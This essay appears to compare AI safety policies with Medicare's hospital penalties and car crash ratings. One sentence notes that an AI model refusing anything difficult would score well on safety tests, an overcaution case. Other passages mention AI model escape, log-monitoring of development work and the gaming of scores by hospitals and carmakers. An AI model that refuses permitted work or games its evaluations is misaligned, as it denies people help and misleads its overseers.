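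The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two are similar for models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, and Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. They differ much more for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that every developer secure such a model so that even attackers backed by leading states would be unlikely to steal it, and prevent misuse by insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, test its models' alignment, and publish the findings. It says it cannot promise more than this on its own.

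The collective-action argument applies better to some precautions than to others. A company that stops development may lose its place to a less careful rival. But keeping an unsafe model from escaping reduces a risk that the company's own model creates, whatever its rivals do. Strong security is in between. It is expensive and slows researchers down, and a thief who can't steal from Anthropic may steal from another company, but it still leaves one fewer target.

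In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives another reason for staying near the front. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Other companies, he writes, almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done this. He adds that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. This is Amodei's own testimony, and he has an obvious interest, but it describes a way for competition to raise standards without published grades.

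Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal capacity. He argues that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In his view, people had come to see the policy as binding on the company, which it never fully was. He also saw such policies as a way for companies to try out safety practices, so that lawmakers could later require the ones that worked. That purpose doesn't depend on any company's promise being unbreakable.

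Critics can answer that a revisable promise still has some force, because a company has to break it in public and explain why. Under the new policy, Anthropic can continue in some dangerous situations without breaking a promise. *The MisAnthropic Statement* counted the weakened pledges against the company, although the AI Safety Index gave its framework a better grade afterwards. Karnofsky's point about lawmakers can also support the critics, because if companies' voluntary practices become the legal minimum, a policy that promises less when rivals are careless gives lawmakers less to copy.

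Anthropic's new policy makes it somewhat harder to justify a risk by arguing that rivals are just as bad. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. If it decides that the industry is creating a high risk and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how much the comparison mattered, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve it in addition to the chief executive. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement but no such approval.

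### Three promises about competitors

Version 3.4 also has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. These can require Anthropic to be more careful, whereas most such clauses at other companies only allow weaker safeguards.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
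| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, if necessary, until it has done so |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort or cost | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

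"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is for AI progress to double in speed, compared with both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Doubling the speed fits two years of progress into one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold one. For this second route, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even faster progress.

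What the appendix requires depends on how capable the competitors are, how careful they are, and how much Anthropic can find out about them.

| Competitors' position | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Far behind in capability | Contain the risk, and delay if necessary |
| Equally capable, and all with strong safeguards | Match their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| Equally capable, and at least one with weak safeguards | Try to adopt better safeguards that are affordable, with no required delay |
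| Impossible to assess | Use its best judgement, with no clear requirement to delay |

The promises are therefore strictest when competition is least threatening. If one capable competitor is careless, Anthropic no longer has to match the others, even though the world is then in more danger. And if Anthropic is six months ahead and spends six months making a model safer, its competitors may catch up, which would end the promise that applies to a leader whether or not the model is safe. But a large lead gives a company room to be careful, as Armstrong and colleagues found in their model of an AI race, and in the appendix Anthropic at least commits to using that room.

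Uncertainty about rivals has opposite effects in the two companies' policies. OpenAI needs rigorous confirmation about a rival before it may lower its safeguards, so it can't justify lowering them by pointing to a rival that nobody can assess. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so uncertainty leaves it freer to continue. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the necessary information. It therefore says that companies should produce safety evidence that others can read, and that it intends to do so itself.

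Williams and Freund gave version 3.0 a mixed verdict but praised its commitment to match competitors' safeguards. That commitment could help considerably if very few companies were at the frontier. If Anthropic had only one capable competitor and that company made a strong safety case, Anthropic would have to match it. If it had four, all four would have to make such a case first, so any one of them could release Anthropic from the commitment by remaining careless. The commitment is also better at preserving strong safeguards than at creating them, because if all five companies adopted it while their safeguards were weak, none would have to improve.

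Anthropic is also free to do more than the appendix requires. It added a sentence to clarify this in version 3.1, after readers found the original wording unclear, and in version 3.4 it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

### The first test

Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold that activates two of these promises. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published a document saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

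It is hard to tell whether the appendix applies, because Anthropic's promises concern a highly capable model that it has or will very soon have, and the filing didn't specify which future models it was referring to or when they would arrive. Even if it does, an outsider would need to know how close OpenAI and Google are to building such a model to work out which promise Anthropic has to keep. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

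In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the confidential version implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it. Even with a numerical threshold, a company may need a great deal of judgement to decide whether it has crossed it.

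Anthropic had also changed the definition in July to specify that steady or slowing AI progress would not meet the threshold, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. It argued that the threshold should mark when AI starts rapidly improving itself, and that steady progress might stay steady. That argument is reasonable, but the change also shows that a company can move an absolute threshold as it gets close to reaching it.

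*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. This went beyond anything the appendix clearly required. OpenAI's leaders wrote the same day that they had paused the training and evaluation of their top models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

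So both companies were willing to slow down at least briefly without a binding agreement. This counts against the strongest form of the collective-action argument, in which no company can risk acting alone. A weaker form could still hold, because a company may be able to risk a short pause but not a long one. Also, Anthropic's pause was on general release, and a company can still use a model internally to speed up its research.

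### Looking for a limit that applies to everyone

A common standard would remove the need to guess what rivals are doing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body. Anthropic suggests in its policy that independent bodies could review companies' safety arguments and enforce high standards by voluntary means until governments do so. Such a body could make the companies' safeguards much easier to compare, but if the companies write the standards, they could also agree on low ones.

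In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for directly limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, quotes their two principles under the same title (Downes, 2026): the limits should evolve, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. He calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh if somebody independent decides when the safeguards are sufficient, but The Rupture Brief reports that the essay names no outside verifier or government overseer.

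The measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November. OpenAI tests each model before the later stages of training, using the company's private code, which it keeps out of the training data. It reports the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

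Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Unlike a standard set by the weakest competitor, the limit wouldn't change if one company ignored it. But a company that kept to it while others didn't would face the same collective-action problem Anthropic describes. The proposal therefore depends on the other companies agreeing to the limit and on somebody being able to check that they keep to it.

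Anthropic replied on 4 December, mainly about the measurement. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's loss figures and pointed out that each company tests on different code, so a loss of 0.8 at one isn't equivalent to 0.8 at another. A shared test could solve that problem, though the companies would have to keep it out of their training data.

Kaplan's other objection would remain even with a perfect shared test. After a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for high-scoring answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but because of this later training they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. The two models would count as equal under a limit on loss, and companies that had reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning,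 which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous.

Kaplan also raised the idea of placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic has begun to do this, and Amodei wants a law requiring it of every frontier developer, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development. Evaluators with the same access as employees could tell whether a company had reached a limit, even by methods that a perplexity test misses. They might also give Anthropic the evidence about its competitors that its conditional promises depend on, if the companies let them share enough of their findings.

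## Medicare's penalties for the worst-ranked hospitals

Medicare, the American public insurer, runs two programmes that compare hospitals with one another and pay the worse ones less. A low ranking can cost a hospital millions of dollars, whereas a low place on an AI scorecard costs a company nothing directly. Together, the two programmes are the largest test of linking payment to relative safety scores. The Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program counts harm that patients suffer during a stay, such as infections. The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program counts patients who are readmitted within 30 days.

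### A quarter of hospitals always lose

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the first programme's rules in *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*. CMS scores hospitals on the rates of five particular infections and on a sixth measure that combines ten complications, including pressure ulcers and falls that break a bone. The worst-scoring quarter of hospitals lose 1% of their Medicare payments for the year. CMS can't replace this ranking with a fixed standard, because the law has required the cut for the worst quarter since October 2014 (CMS, 2025). In the fiscal year that began in October 2026, about 721 of 2,891 hospitals will lose money this way, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), a guide for hospital finance staff.

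To score a measure, CMS replaces extreme values with less extreme ones, then calculates how many standard deviations a hospital is from the average. It then averages the six results. The table shows infections per 1,000 patients for four invented hospitals on a single measure, with the score in brackets.

| Hospital | At first | Every hospital halves its infections | Only D halves its infections |
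|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (-1.34) | 1 (-1.34) | 2 (-1.41) |
| B | 4 (-0.45) | 2 (-0.45) | 4 (0) |
| C | 6 (0.45) | 3 (0.45) | 6 (1.41) |
| D | 8 (1.34) | 4 (1.34) | 4 (0) |
| Loses 1% | D | D | C |

If every hospital halves its infections, no score changes. D is then as safe as B was at first, but still pays a penalty that B never paid. If every hospital's infections doubled instead, A, B and C would still pay nothing.

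The tournament gives D a reason to improve, as it is meant to, because D avoids the penalty if it improves faster than C. But the 1% cut is all or nothing, so hospitals far from the threshold on either side have little reason to try harder, as in any unequal contest.

### Did the cut make hospitals safer?

CMS penalises hospitals for having more infections than others, so simply comparing penalised hospitals with the rest can't show whether the penalty works. *Changes in hospital safety following penalties in the US Hospital Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Sankaran, Sukul and colleagues, 2019) instead compared hospitals just on either side of the penalty cutoff. Hospitals with almost the same score are probably similar in other ways too, so if the penalty works, those that paid it should improve more afterwards.

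The study covered 3,238 hospitals and about 15.5 million episodes of care between July 2014 and November 2016. For hospitals just past the penalty cutoff, the penalty was associated with 0.16 fewer hospital-acquired conditions per 1,000 episodes (uncertainty range: 0.53 fewer to 0.20 more), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deaths and readmissions did not change significantly either. Penalised hospitals averaged 2.72 hospital-acquired conditions per 1,000 episodes, so the results do not rule out a real improvement of up to about a fifth, but they do not show one.

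This method also misses any effect of the threat of a penalty, which is how a tournament is mostly meant to work. Hospitals on both sides of the line knew they might lose money, and both may have worked harder because of it, so comparing them shows only the effect of paying the penalty.

Other researchers have looked for an effect of the threat of penalties by comparing trends before and after the programme began. *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program Is Not Associated With Additional Patient Safety Improvement* (Sheetz, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) used 2010 to 2018 records from a group of Michigan hospitals and found no improvement beyond existing trends. These hospitals already belonged to a surgical collaborative, so they may have had less room to improve than most. *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) compared infections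 after colon surgery and abdominal hysterectomy, which the programme targets, with infections after other operations. The trends did not differ significantly, but the data end in September 2015, only a year after the first penalties. A broader study of Medicare's payment incentives found no measurable association with urinary infections from catheters (Medical Xpress, *Government payment policies tied to hospital performance fail to improve patient safety*, 2019).

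None of these studies is decisive alone, but they use different methods and none finds a benefit. This may be because hospitals have so many different things to fix. Kyle Sheetz points out in the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Federal program that punishes hospitals may not improve patient outcomes* that preventing falls may be unrelated to preventing infections from catheters in large veins. A hospital needs a separate strategy for each problem, but the penalty is a single 1% cut that depends on all of them together.

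Hospitals may also be unable to predict what will get them penalised. *Measurement matters* (Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues, 2021) used discharge records from 14 states to test how changes in the scoring method affected which hospitals were penalised. The penalties were highly sensitive to these changes, which CMS generally announced after the period being scored had ended. Many hospitals score close to the penalty threshold, so a small revision can move them across it, and a hospital that improved could still be penalised.

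The American Hospital Association argues that hospitals that look hardest for errors find more of them and so get worse scores. As the hospitals' trade body, it has an interest in opposing the penalties, but its argument is plausible and would apply to AI developers too. A company that searches thoroughly for dangerous behaviour in its models and publishes what it finds could look worse than one that barely searches.

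The penalties also fall unevenly. In *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues (2024) found that, among 3,117 hospitals, major teaching hospitals that treat many poor patients were twice as likely to be penalized as hospitals that do neither. These hospitals may have patients who are sicker in ways the scoring misses, or they may provide worse care. Taking away 1% of their income doesn't obviously help in either case.

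The hospital association wants Congress to give credit for improvement. Medicare already does this in a third programme, Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, which withholds 2% of every hospital's basic payments and redistributes the money by score. On each measure, a hospital earns points for either its level or its improvement, whichever gives it more, and CMS publishes most of the standards years ahead. The payments are still relative, since one hospital's bonus comes out of another's 2%. Maryland, whose hospitals are exempt from the 1% cut, goes further for readmissions. Alongside a percentile target, its Health Services Cost Review Commission sets a target that every hospital could meet, a 5% reduction over four years.

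### A charge for each extra readmission

The readmissions programme began cutting payments in October 2012. It now covers heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease, bypass surgery, and hip and knee replacements. For each condition, CMS divides a hospital's readmissions, adjusted for chance variation, by the number expected if an average hospital had treated the same patients. A ratio of 1.10 means 10% more readmissions than expected. Until 2018 CMS cut a hospital's payments if its ratio was above 1. Since fiscal year 2019 it has compared the ratio with the median of a peer group of hospitals with a similar share of patients who also qualify for Medicaid, the insurer for people on low incomes.

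An invented example shows how the money works. A hospital admits 200 heart failure patients, and an average hospital would expect 40 of them to return. This hospital has 44, a ratio of 1.10, while its peers' median is 1. CMS treats 10% of the hospital's heart failure payments as excess, which is the price of 20 admissions. If the hospital prevents one readmission, its ratio drops to 1.075 and the excess to the price of 15 admissions. It therefore saves the price of five admissions by preventing one, and gives up only the payment for the readmission itself. (The real formula has some further adjustments, and caps the total cut at 3% of basic payments.)

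The incentive is therefore much stronger than the average penalty suggests. HFMA estimates that average at 0.48% of payments among penalized hospitals. Unlike the 1% cut, the penalty shrinks with every readmission prevented by a hospital whose readmission rate is above the median. The hospital gains nothing more for that condition once it reaches the median, which is how one would design a penalty to produce a race to adequacy.

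*Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, are paying a penalty in the current fiscal year, up from 78% the year before. More than half of hospitals can be penalized because a hospital pays if it is above the median on any one condition. If hospitals' results on three conditions were unrelated, only one hospital in eight would be at or below the median on all three, so about 88% would pay a penalty.

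The rise to 80% may simply reflect new data, because this is the first year in which CMS has counted patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. It doesn't mean that readmissions went up. If they fell by the same proportion everywhere, the ratios and penalties would stay the same. From fiscal year 2030, CMS will also count sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, towards penalties. It had planned to start a year earlier, but hospitals asked for more time to see their results first.

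Peer groups resolved the complaint that the penalties were unfair to hospitals serving many poor patients. *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals under Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* found that these hospitals cut their readmissions at least as much as others after the programme began, but that a larger share of them paid penalties in every year from 2013 to 2016. This was because they had started further behind. By fiscal year 2026, the hospitals with the most low-income patients faced an average penalty of 0.33%, against 0.35% for those with the fewest, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026*. Peer grouping works like the handicap that Lazear and Rosen recommended for unequal contests. It is fairer to hospitals, but it doesn't make patients safer at a hospital with a weak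 peer group.

### How much of the fall in readmissions was real

*Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues, 2016) found that the readmission rate fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015 for the conditions first targeted, and from 15.3% to 13.1% for other conditions. Most of the decline came soon after Congress passed the law in 2010, before any hospital had paid a penalty. The threat of penalties seems to have mattered, although the drop in readmissions for other conditions suggests that something else also contributed, or that hospitals had improved their discharge planning for all patients.

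Hospitals can lower their readmission count without making anyone healthier by keeping returning patients "under observation", which Medicare doesn't count as a readmission. Observation stays after treatment for the targeted conditions rose from 2.6% to 4.7%, enough to account for more than half of the fall in readmissions if each additional stay had replaced one. But observation stays rose almost as much for other conditions, and the hospitals that increased them most were not the ones whose readmissions fell most. Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that hospitals had not simply relabelled readmissions as observation stays.

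Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019) reported less reassuring results in *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge*. They counted every return to hospital, including emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Total returns rose between 2012 and 2015 because emergency visits and observation stays increased by more than readmissions fell. Some of those patients may have been better off at home than in a ward, but the programme evidently did not stop them from needing hospital care.

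A change in paperwork explains another part of the decline. Around the time the programme started, Medicare began letting hospitals list up to 25 diagnoses per patient on its electronic forms, instead of about ten. Patients with more recorded diagnoses look sicker, which raises the expected number of readmissions and lowers the adjusted rate, even if no hospital cheats. When Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) corrected for this in *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, the fall in adjusted rates for the targeted conditions shrank by 48%.

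Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, tried to separate better care from other responses by comparing hospitals that had more money at stake with those that had less. The paper found that the penalties accounted for about two-thirds of the observed fall in readmissions. For heart attacks, about half of the fall came from better care and the rest from hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted. If that is right, the programme improved care, but much of its apparent success was gaming or something close to it.

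It is harder to tell whether hospitals stopped improving once they were good enough. Desai, Ross and colleagues (2016) found that penalised hospitals reduced readmissions faster than hospitals that escaped penalties, so the worse hospitals seemed to be catching up. But Joshi, Nuckols and colleagues (2019), in *Regression to the Mean in the Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, attributed most of the catching up to the tendency of extreme results to move back towards the average.

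### The dispute over deaths

A hospital that is reluctant to readmit patients might send away some who needed to stay. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues, 2018) looked for signs of this in about eight million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015, comparing deaths in the 30 days after discharge with the earlier trend. After the penalties took effect, the death rate for heart failure rose by 0.25 percentage points more than the trend implied, or about 25 extra deaths for every 10,000 patients discharged. For pneumonia, the difference was 0.40 percentage points. There was no such increase for heart attacks.

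The extra deaths were mainly among patients who had not gone back into hospital, as you would expect if hospitals were turning people away. But when Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant association with the programme. That count includes deaths during the first stay, so some patients who would once have died in hospital may have been dying soon after they left. The researchers said their study design couldn't show whether the policy caused the extra deaths.

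Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*, studied much the same patients and reached a different conclusion. Deaths after heart failure had been rising for years before the programme, and they found no change in the rate of increase when Congress announced the penalties or when the penalties began. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* found that deaths after heart failure were 0.67 percentage points above projections among white patients but not significantly above them among Black patients, whose readmissions had fallen more. Deaths after pneumonia were close to projections in both groups, which conflicts with the 2018 finding.

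The disagreement is mostly about what would have happened without the programme. The programme started at almost every large hospital at once, so there is no good comparison group, and each research team has to project the earlier trend forward in its own way. Patients also changed. If hospitals increasingly treated mild cases without admitting them, those still admitted would be sicker, and more would die even with the same care. The evidence isn't strong enough to say that the penalties killed people, or to rule it out.

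### Surgeons who could choose their patients

Turning patients away is an older problem in hospital scoring. In 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, and soon added each surgeon's. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but no adjustment captures everything a surgeon can see in a patient.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients with a 2% risk of death and ten very ill patients with a 20% risk. On average, 3.8 of them die. If the state's formula puts the very ill patients' risk at only 12%, the expected number of deaths is 3.0, and the surgeon's average is 27% above it. If the surgeon refused the ten very ill patients, average and expected deaths would both be 1.8, and the surgeon's score would improve with no improvement in skill.

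In a Pennsylvania survey by Schneider and Epstein (1996), 63% of surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for those patients.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested how report cards affected patients in *Is More Information Better?*, using Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with states that had no report cards. They followed everyone who had a heart attack as well as those who had surgery, because surgeons' choices affect who has surgery but not who has a heart attack. Bypass surgery became more common but shifted towards healthier patients. Sick patients went more often to teaching hospitals, which was probably a benefit. Overall, though, costs rose and health got worse, particularly for the sickest patients, who had more heart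 failure and repeat heart attacks. They concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run.

There is also good evidence that report cards improved surgery. Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994) found that New York's adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, estimated that 41% of this fall was again due to coding, because hospitals had begun to record many more risk factors. But Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) found that the unadjusted death rate among Medicare patients fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. They found no sign that more New Yorkers were leaving the state for surgery.

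These findings can all be true because they concern different people. Patients who had operations in New York probably became safer, partly because surgery improved and partly because the patients were healthier, but some of the people who most needed an operation may not have had one. A score based only on the patients a surgeon agrees to treat can't show that harm. An AI model that refuses anything difficult benefits in the same way, unless the safety test also counts unhelpful refusals.

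### Why AI companies would be harder to score

Medicare's problems arose under mostly better conditions than those in AI. Sankaran and colleagues could compare hundreds of similar hospitals near the cutoff for a penalty. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, so its worst quarter would be about two. Nobody could learn much by comparing the second-worst company with the third-worst.

Medicare also counts harms that have already happened. Hospitals see infections and deaths every week, so a bad hospital leaves a record, even if the numbers are noisy. The catastrophes that worry AI safety researchers have left no such record. AI testers can collect larger samples, though, because they can send a model thousands of prompts in a day, while a small hospital may see only a handful of cases of a particular infection in a year.

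The largest difference is that Medicare has more power over the hospitals it ranks. It pays for so much hospital care that few hospitals can afford to leave it, and it deducts penalties from its payments before hospitals receive them. An AI company can ignore the Future of Life Institute's survey and lose only a fraction of a grade. A government that bought a great deal of AI could do something closer to what Medicare does, though it would be one customer among many. Evidence from the two programmes suggests that it should penalise each failure and not only finishing in the bottom quarter, because hospitals responded to penalties for each failure, in both good ways and bad, while researchers have struggled to find any response to the bottom-quarter penalty.

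## Car crash ratings

Crash ratings are the strongest evidence that public scoring can keep raising safety. For three decades carmakers have redesigned cars to score better, and people in the better-rated cars are less likely to die. Crash testers measure each car against published criteria, so any number of cars can earn the top mark. Medicare, by contrast, penalises a quarter of hospitals every year, no matter how safe they all become.

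### How the testers score a car

The United States has two crash-testing programmes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a government agency, gives cars up to five stars. In its frontal test, the whole width of the car hits a barrier, which mainly tests the seat belts and airbags. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by car insurers, began its ratings in 1995 to fill gaps in the government's. In its first test, only 40% of the car's front hit the barrier, which is harder on the car's structure. IIHS can also change its tests more easily. NHTSA has to follow a long policy process and hear from the industry first, according to Kelley Blue Book's *45 Vehicles Win Top IIHS Safety Award*.

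IIHS rates a car as good, acceptable, marginal or poor on each test. In frontal crash tests, its engineers measure how far the wreckage pushes into the space around the driver, what injuries a person in the dummy's place would have suffered, and how well the belts and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. Cars that do well enough on every required test earn a Top Safety Pick award or the more demanding Top Safety Pick+.

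Euro NCAP, the main European programme, has tested cars since 1997. Its current scheme, announced for 2026 (Euro NCAP, 2025), gives a percentage score for each of four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash. Each star rating requires a minimum score in every stage, so a strong car body can't make up for poor brakes. The AI Safety Index has no such minimum, so Anthropic can rank first with a D+ for existential safety.

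The testers publish their procedures in detail. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol (Version I)* (2012), for example, requires the car's speed to be within 1 km/h of 64.4 km/h. Any maker can therefore run the same test before it sells a car. Carbuyer's *Top marks new Skoda Kodiaq and Superb achieve five star safety scores* reports that Euro NCAP anonymously buys the car it tests. This makes it hard for a maker to supply a specially prepared one.

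Carmakers care about crash ratings because they probably affect sales. WardsAuto (2026) mentions dealer surveys suggesting that good ratings help sell some models. Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* says new brands increasingly regard Euro NCAP stars as essential for competing in Europe.

### Fewer deaths in better-rated cars

IIHS (2025) summarises how cars rated good on its tests compare with cars rated poor in real crashes.

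| Test | Years in use | Good compared with poor |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap front (original) | 1995–2024 | Driver 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle |
| Side (original) | 2003–2022 | Driver 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash |
| Roof strength | 2009–2022 | Driver's risk of death or serious injury 34% lower in a rollover |
| Head restraints and seats | 1995–2022 | 15% fewer neck injuries in rear impacts |
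| Small overlap front, driver's side | 2012 onwards | Driver 12% less likely to die in any frontal crash |

IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared driver deaths per crash across ratings, using frontal crashes that police recorded between 2012 and 2020. It adjusted for vehicle type and weight and for driver characteristics. Compared with a poor rating, a marginal rating was associated with a 5% lower risk of death, an acceptable rating with 11% and a good rating with 12%, so almost all of the benefit came from reaching acceptable.

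The 12% probably understates the test's effect. In a small overlap crash, only the front corner of the car hits something. Crash databases don't identify these crashes, so the researchers had to count all frontal crashes. Suppose 100 drivers of poor-rated cars die, 25 of them in small overlap crashes, which is roughly the share IIHS had found among serious crashes. Twelve fewer deaths would cut the total by 12%, but if all twelve came from those 25, the risk in small overlap crashes would have fallen by about half.

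However, good-rated cars may also have been newer designs with better brakes and airbags, and adjusting for weight and driver would not remove that difference. IIHS was also evaluating its own programme.

Even a perfect comparison of this kind would show only that good-rated cars are safer, not that the ratings led manufacturers to build them. Regulation also changed over the same years. In 2010 the government adopted rules for the size and position of head restraints that matched IIHS's requirements, and between 2013 and 2017 it phased in a roof standard close to the level for a good rating. Manufacturers might have strengthened their roofs because of the law alone, though IIHS had been testing roofs since 2009 and its work may have influenced the law.

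National death totals don't settle the question either, because many other things affect them. Electronic stability control made rollovers much rarer, regardless of roof strength. Pedestrian deaths rose for a decade before IIHS began testing pedestrian protection in 2019, while cars were getting steadily better at protecting their occupants.

### The small overlap test

The small overlap test gives clearer evidence about causation, because for years IIHS was the only organisation that ran it. By 2012 almost every car did well in the moderate overlap test, but drivers of those cars were still dying in frontal crashes. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured them were small overlap crashes, often with a tree, a pole or the corner of another vehicle. An impact at the front corner can miss the car's main energy-absorbing structure, which sits closer to the middle,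 and push the wheel back towards the driver's feet.

In the new test, the driver's-side 25% of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. IIHS started with 11 luxury and near-luxury cars, since these usually get new safety features first. Two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor (Insurance Journal, 2012). The four poor ones were a Mercedes-Benz, an Audi and two Lexuses. IIHS's president, Adrian Lund, said most makers designed their cars "to ace" the moderate overlap test and the government's full-width test, according to Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings in New IIHS Frontal Crash*.

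One of the two cars rated good was a Volvo. Volvo had run similar tests of its own since the late 1980s, more than twenty years before anyone rated its cars on such tests. So at least one company went beyond what the testers measured, and its car showed other carmakers that the problem could be solved.

The other makers caught up quickly. By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). The most common change was to strengthen the compartment around the driver, sometimes just by making the metal a few millimetres thicker.

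IIHS engineers then crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger's side (Mueller and Nolan, 2016, *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*). Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating again. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's structure gave way by up to 13 inches more than it had on the driver's side, and its door came open. The Nissan Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off.

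Once the engineers removed the bumper covers, the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the left and right. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides but were also much weaker on the right, probably because their makers used stronger or thicker metal only on the left. An inspector would have missed the weakness in these two models without a crash test.

As a check, the engineers ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of two of the vehicles, the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both did well. IIHS engineer Becky Mueller explained that many models are sold worldwide, and that countries where people drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car. Makers had protected both sides against the moderate overlap crash, which was tested on both, but several had protected only the side that IIHS tested in the newer crash.

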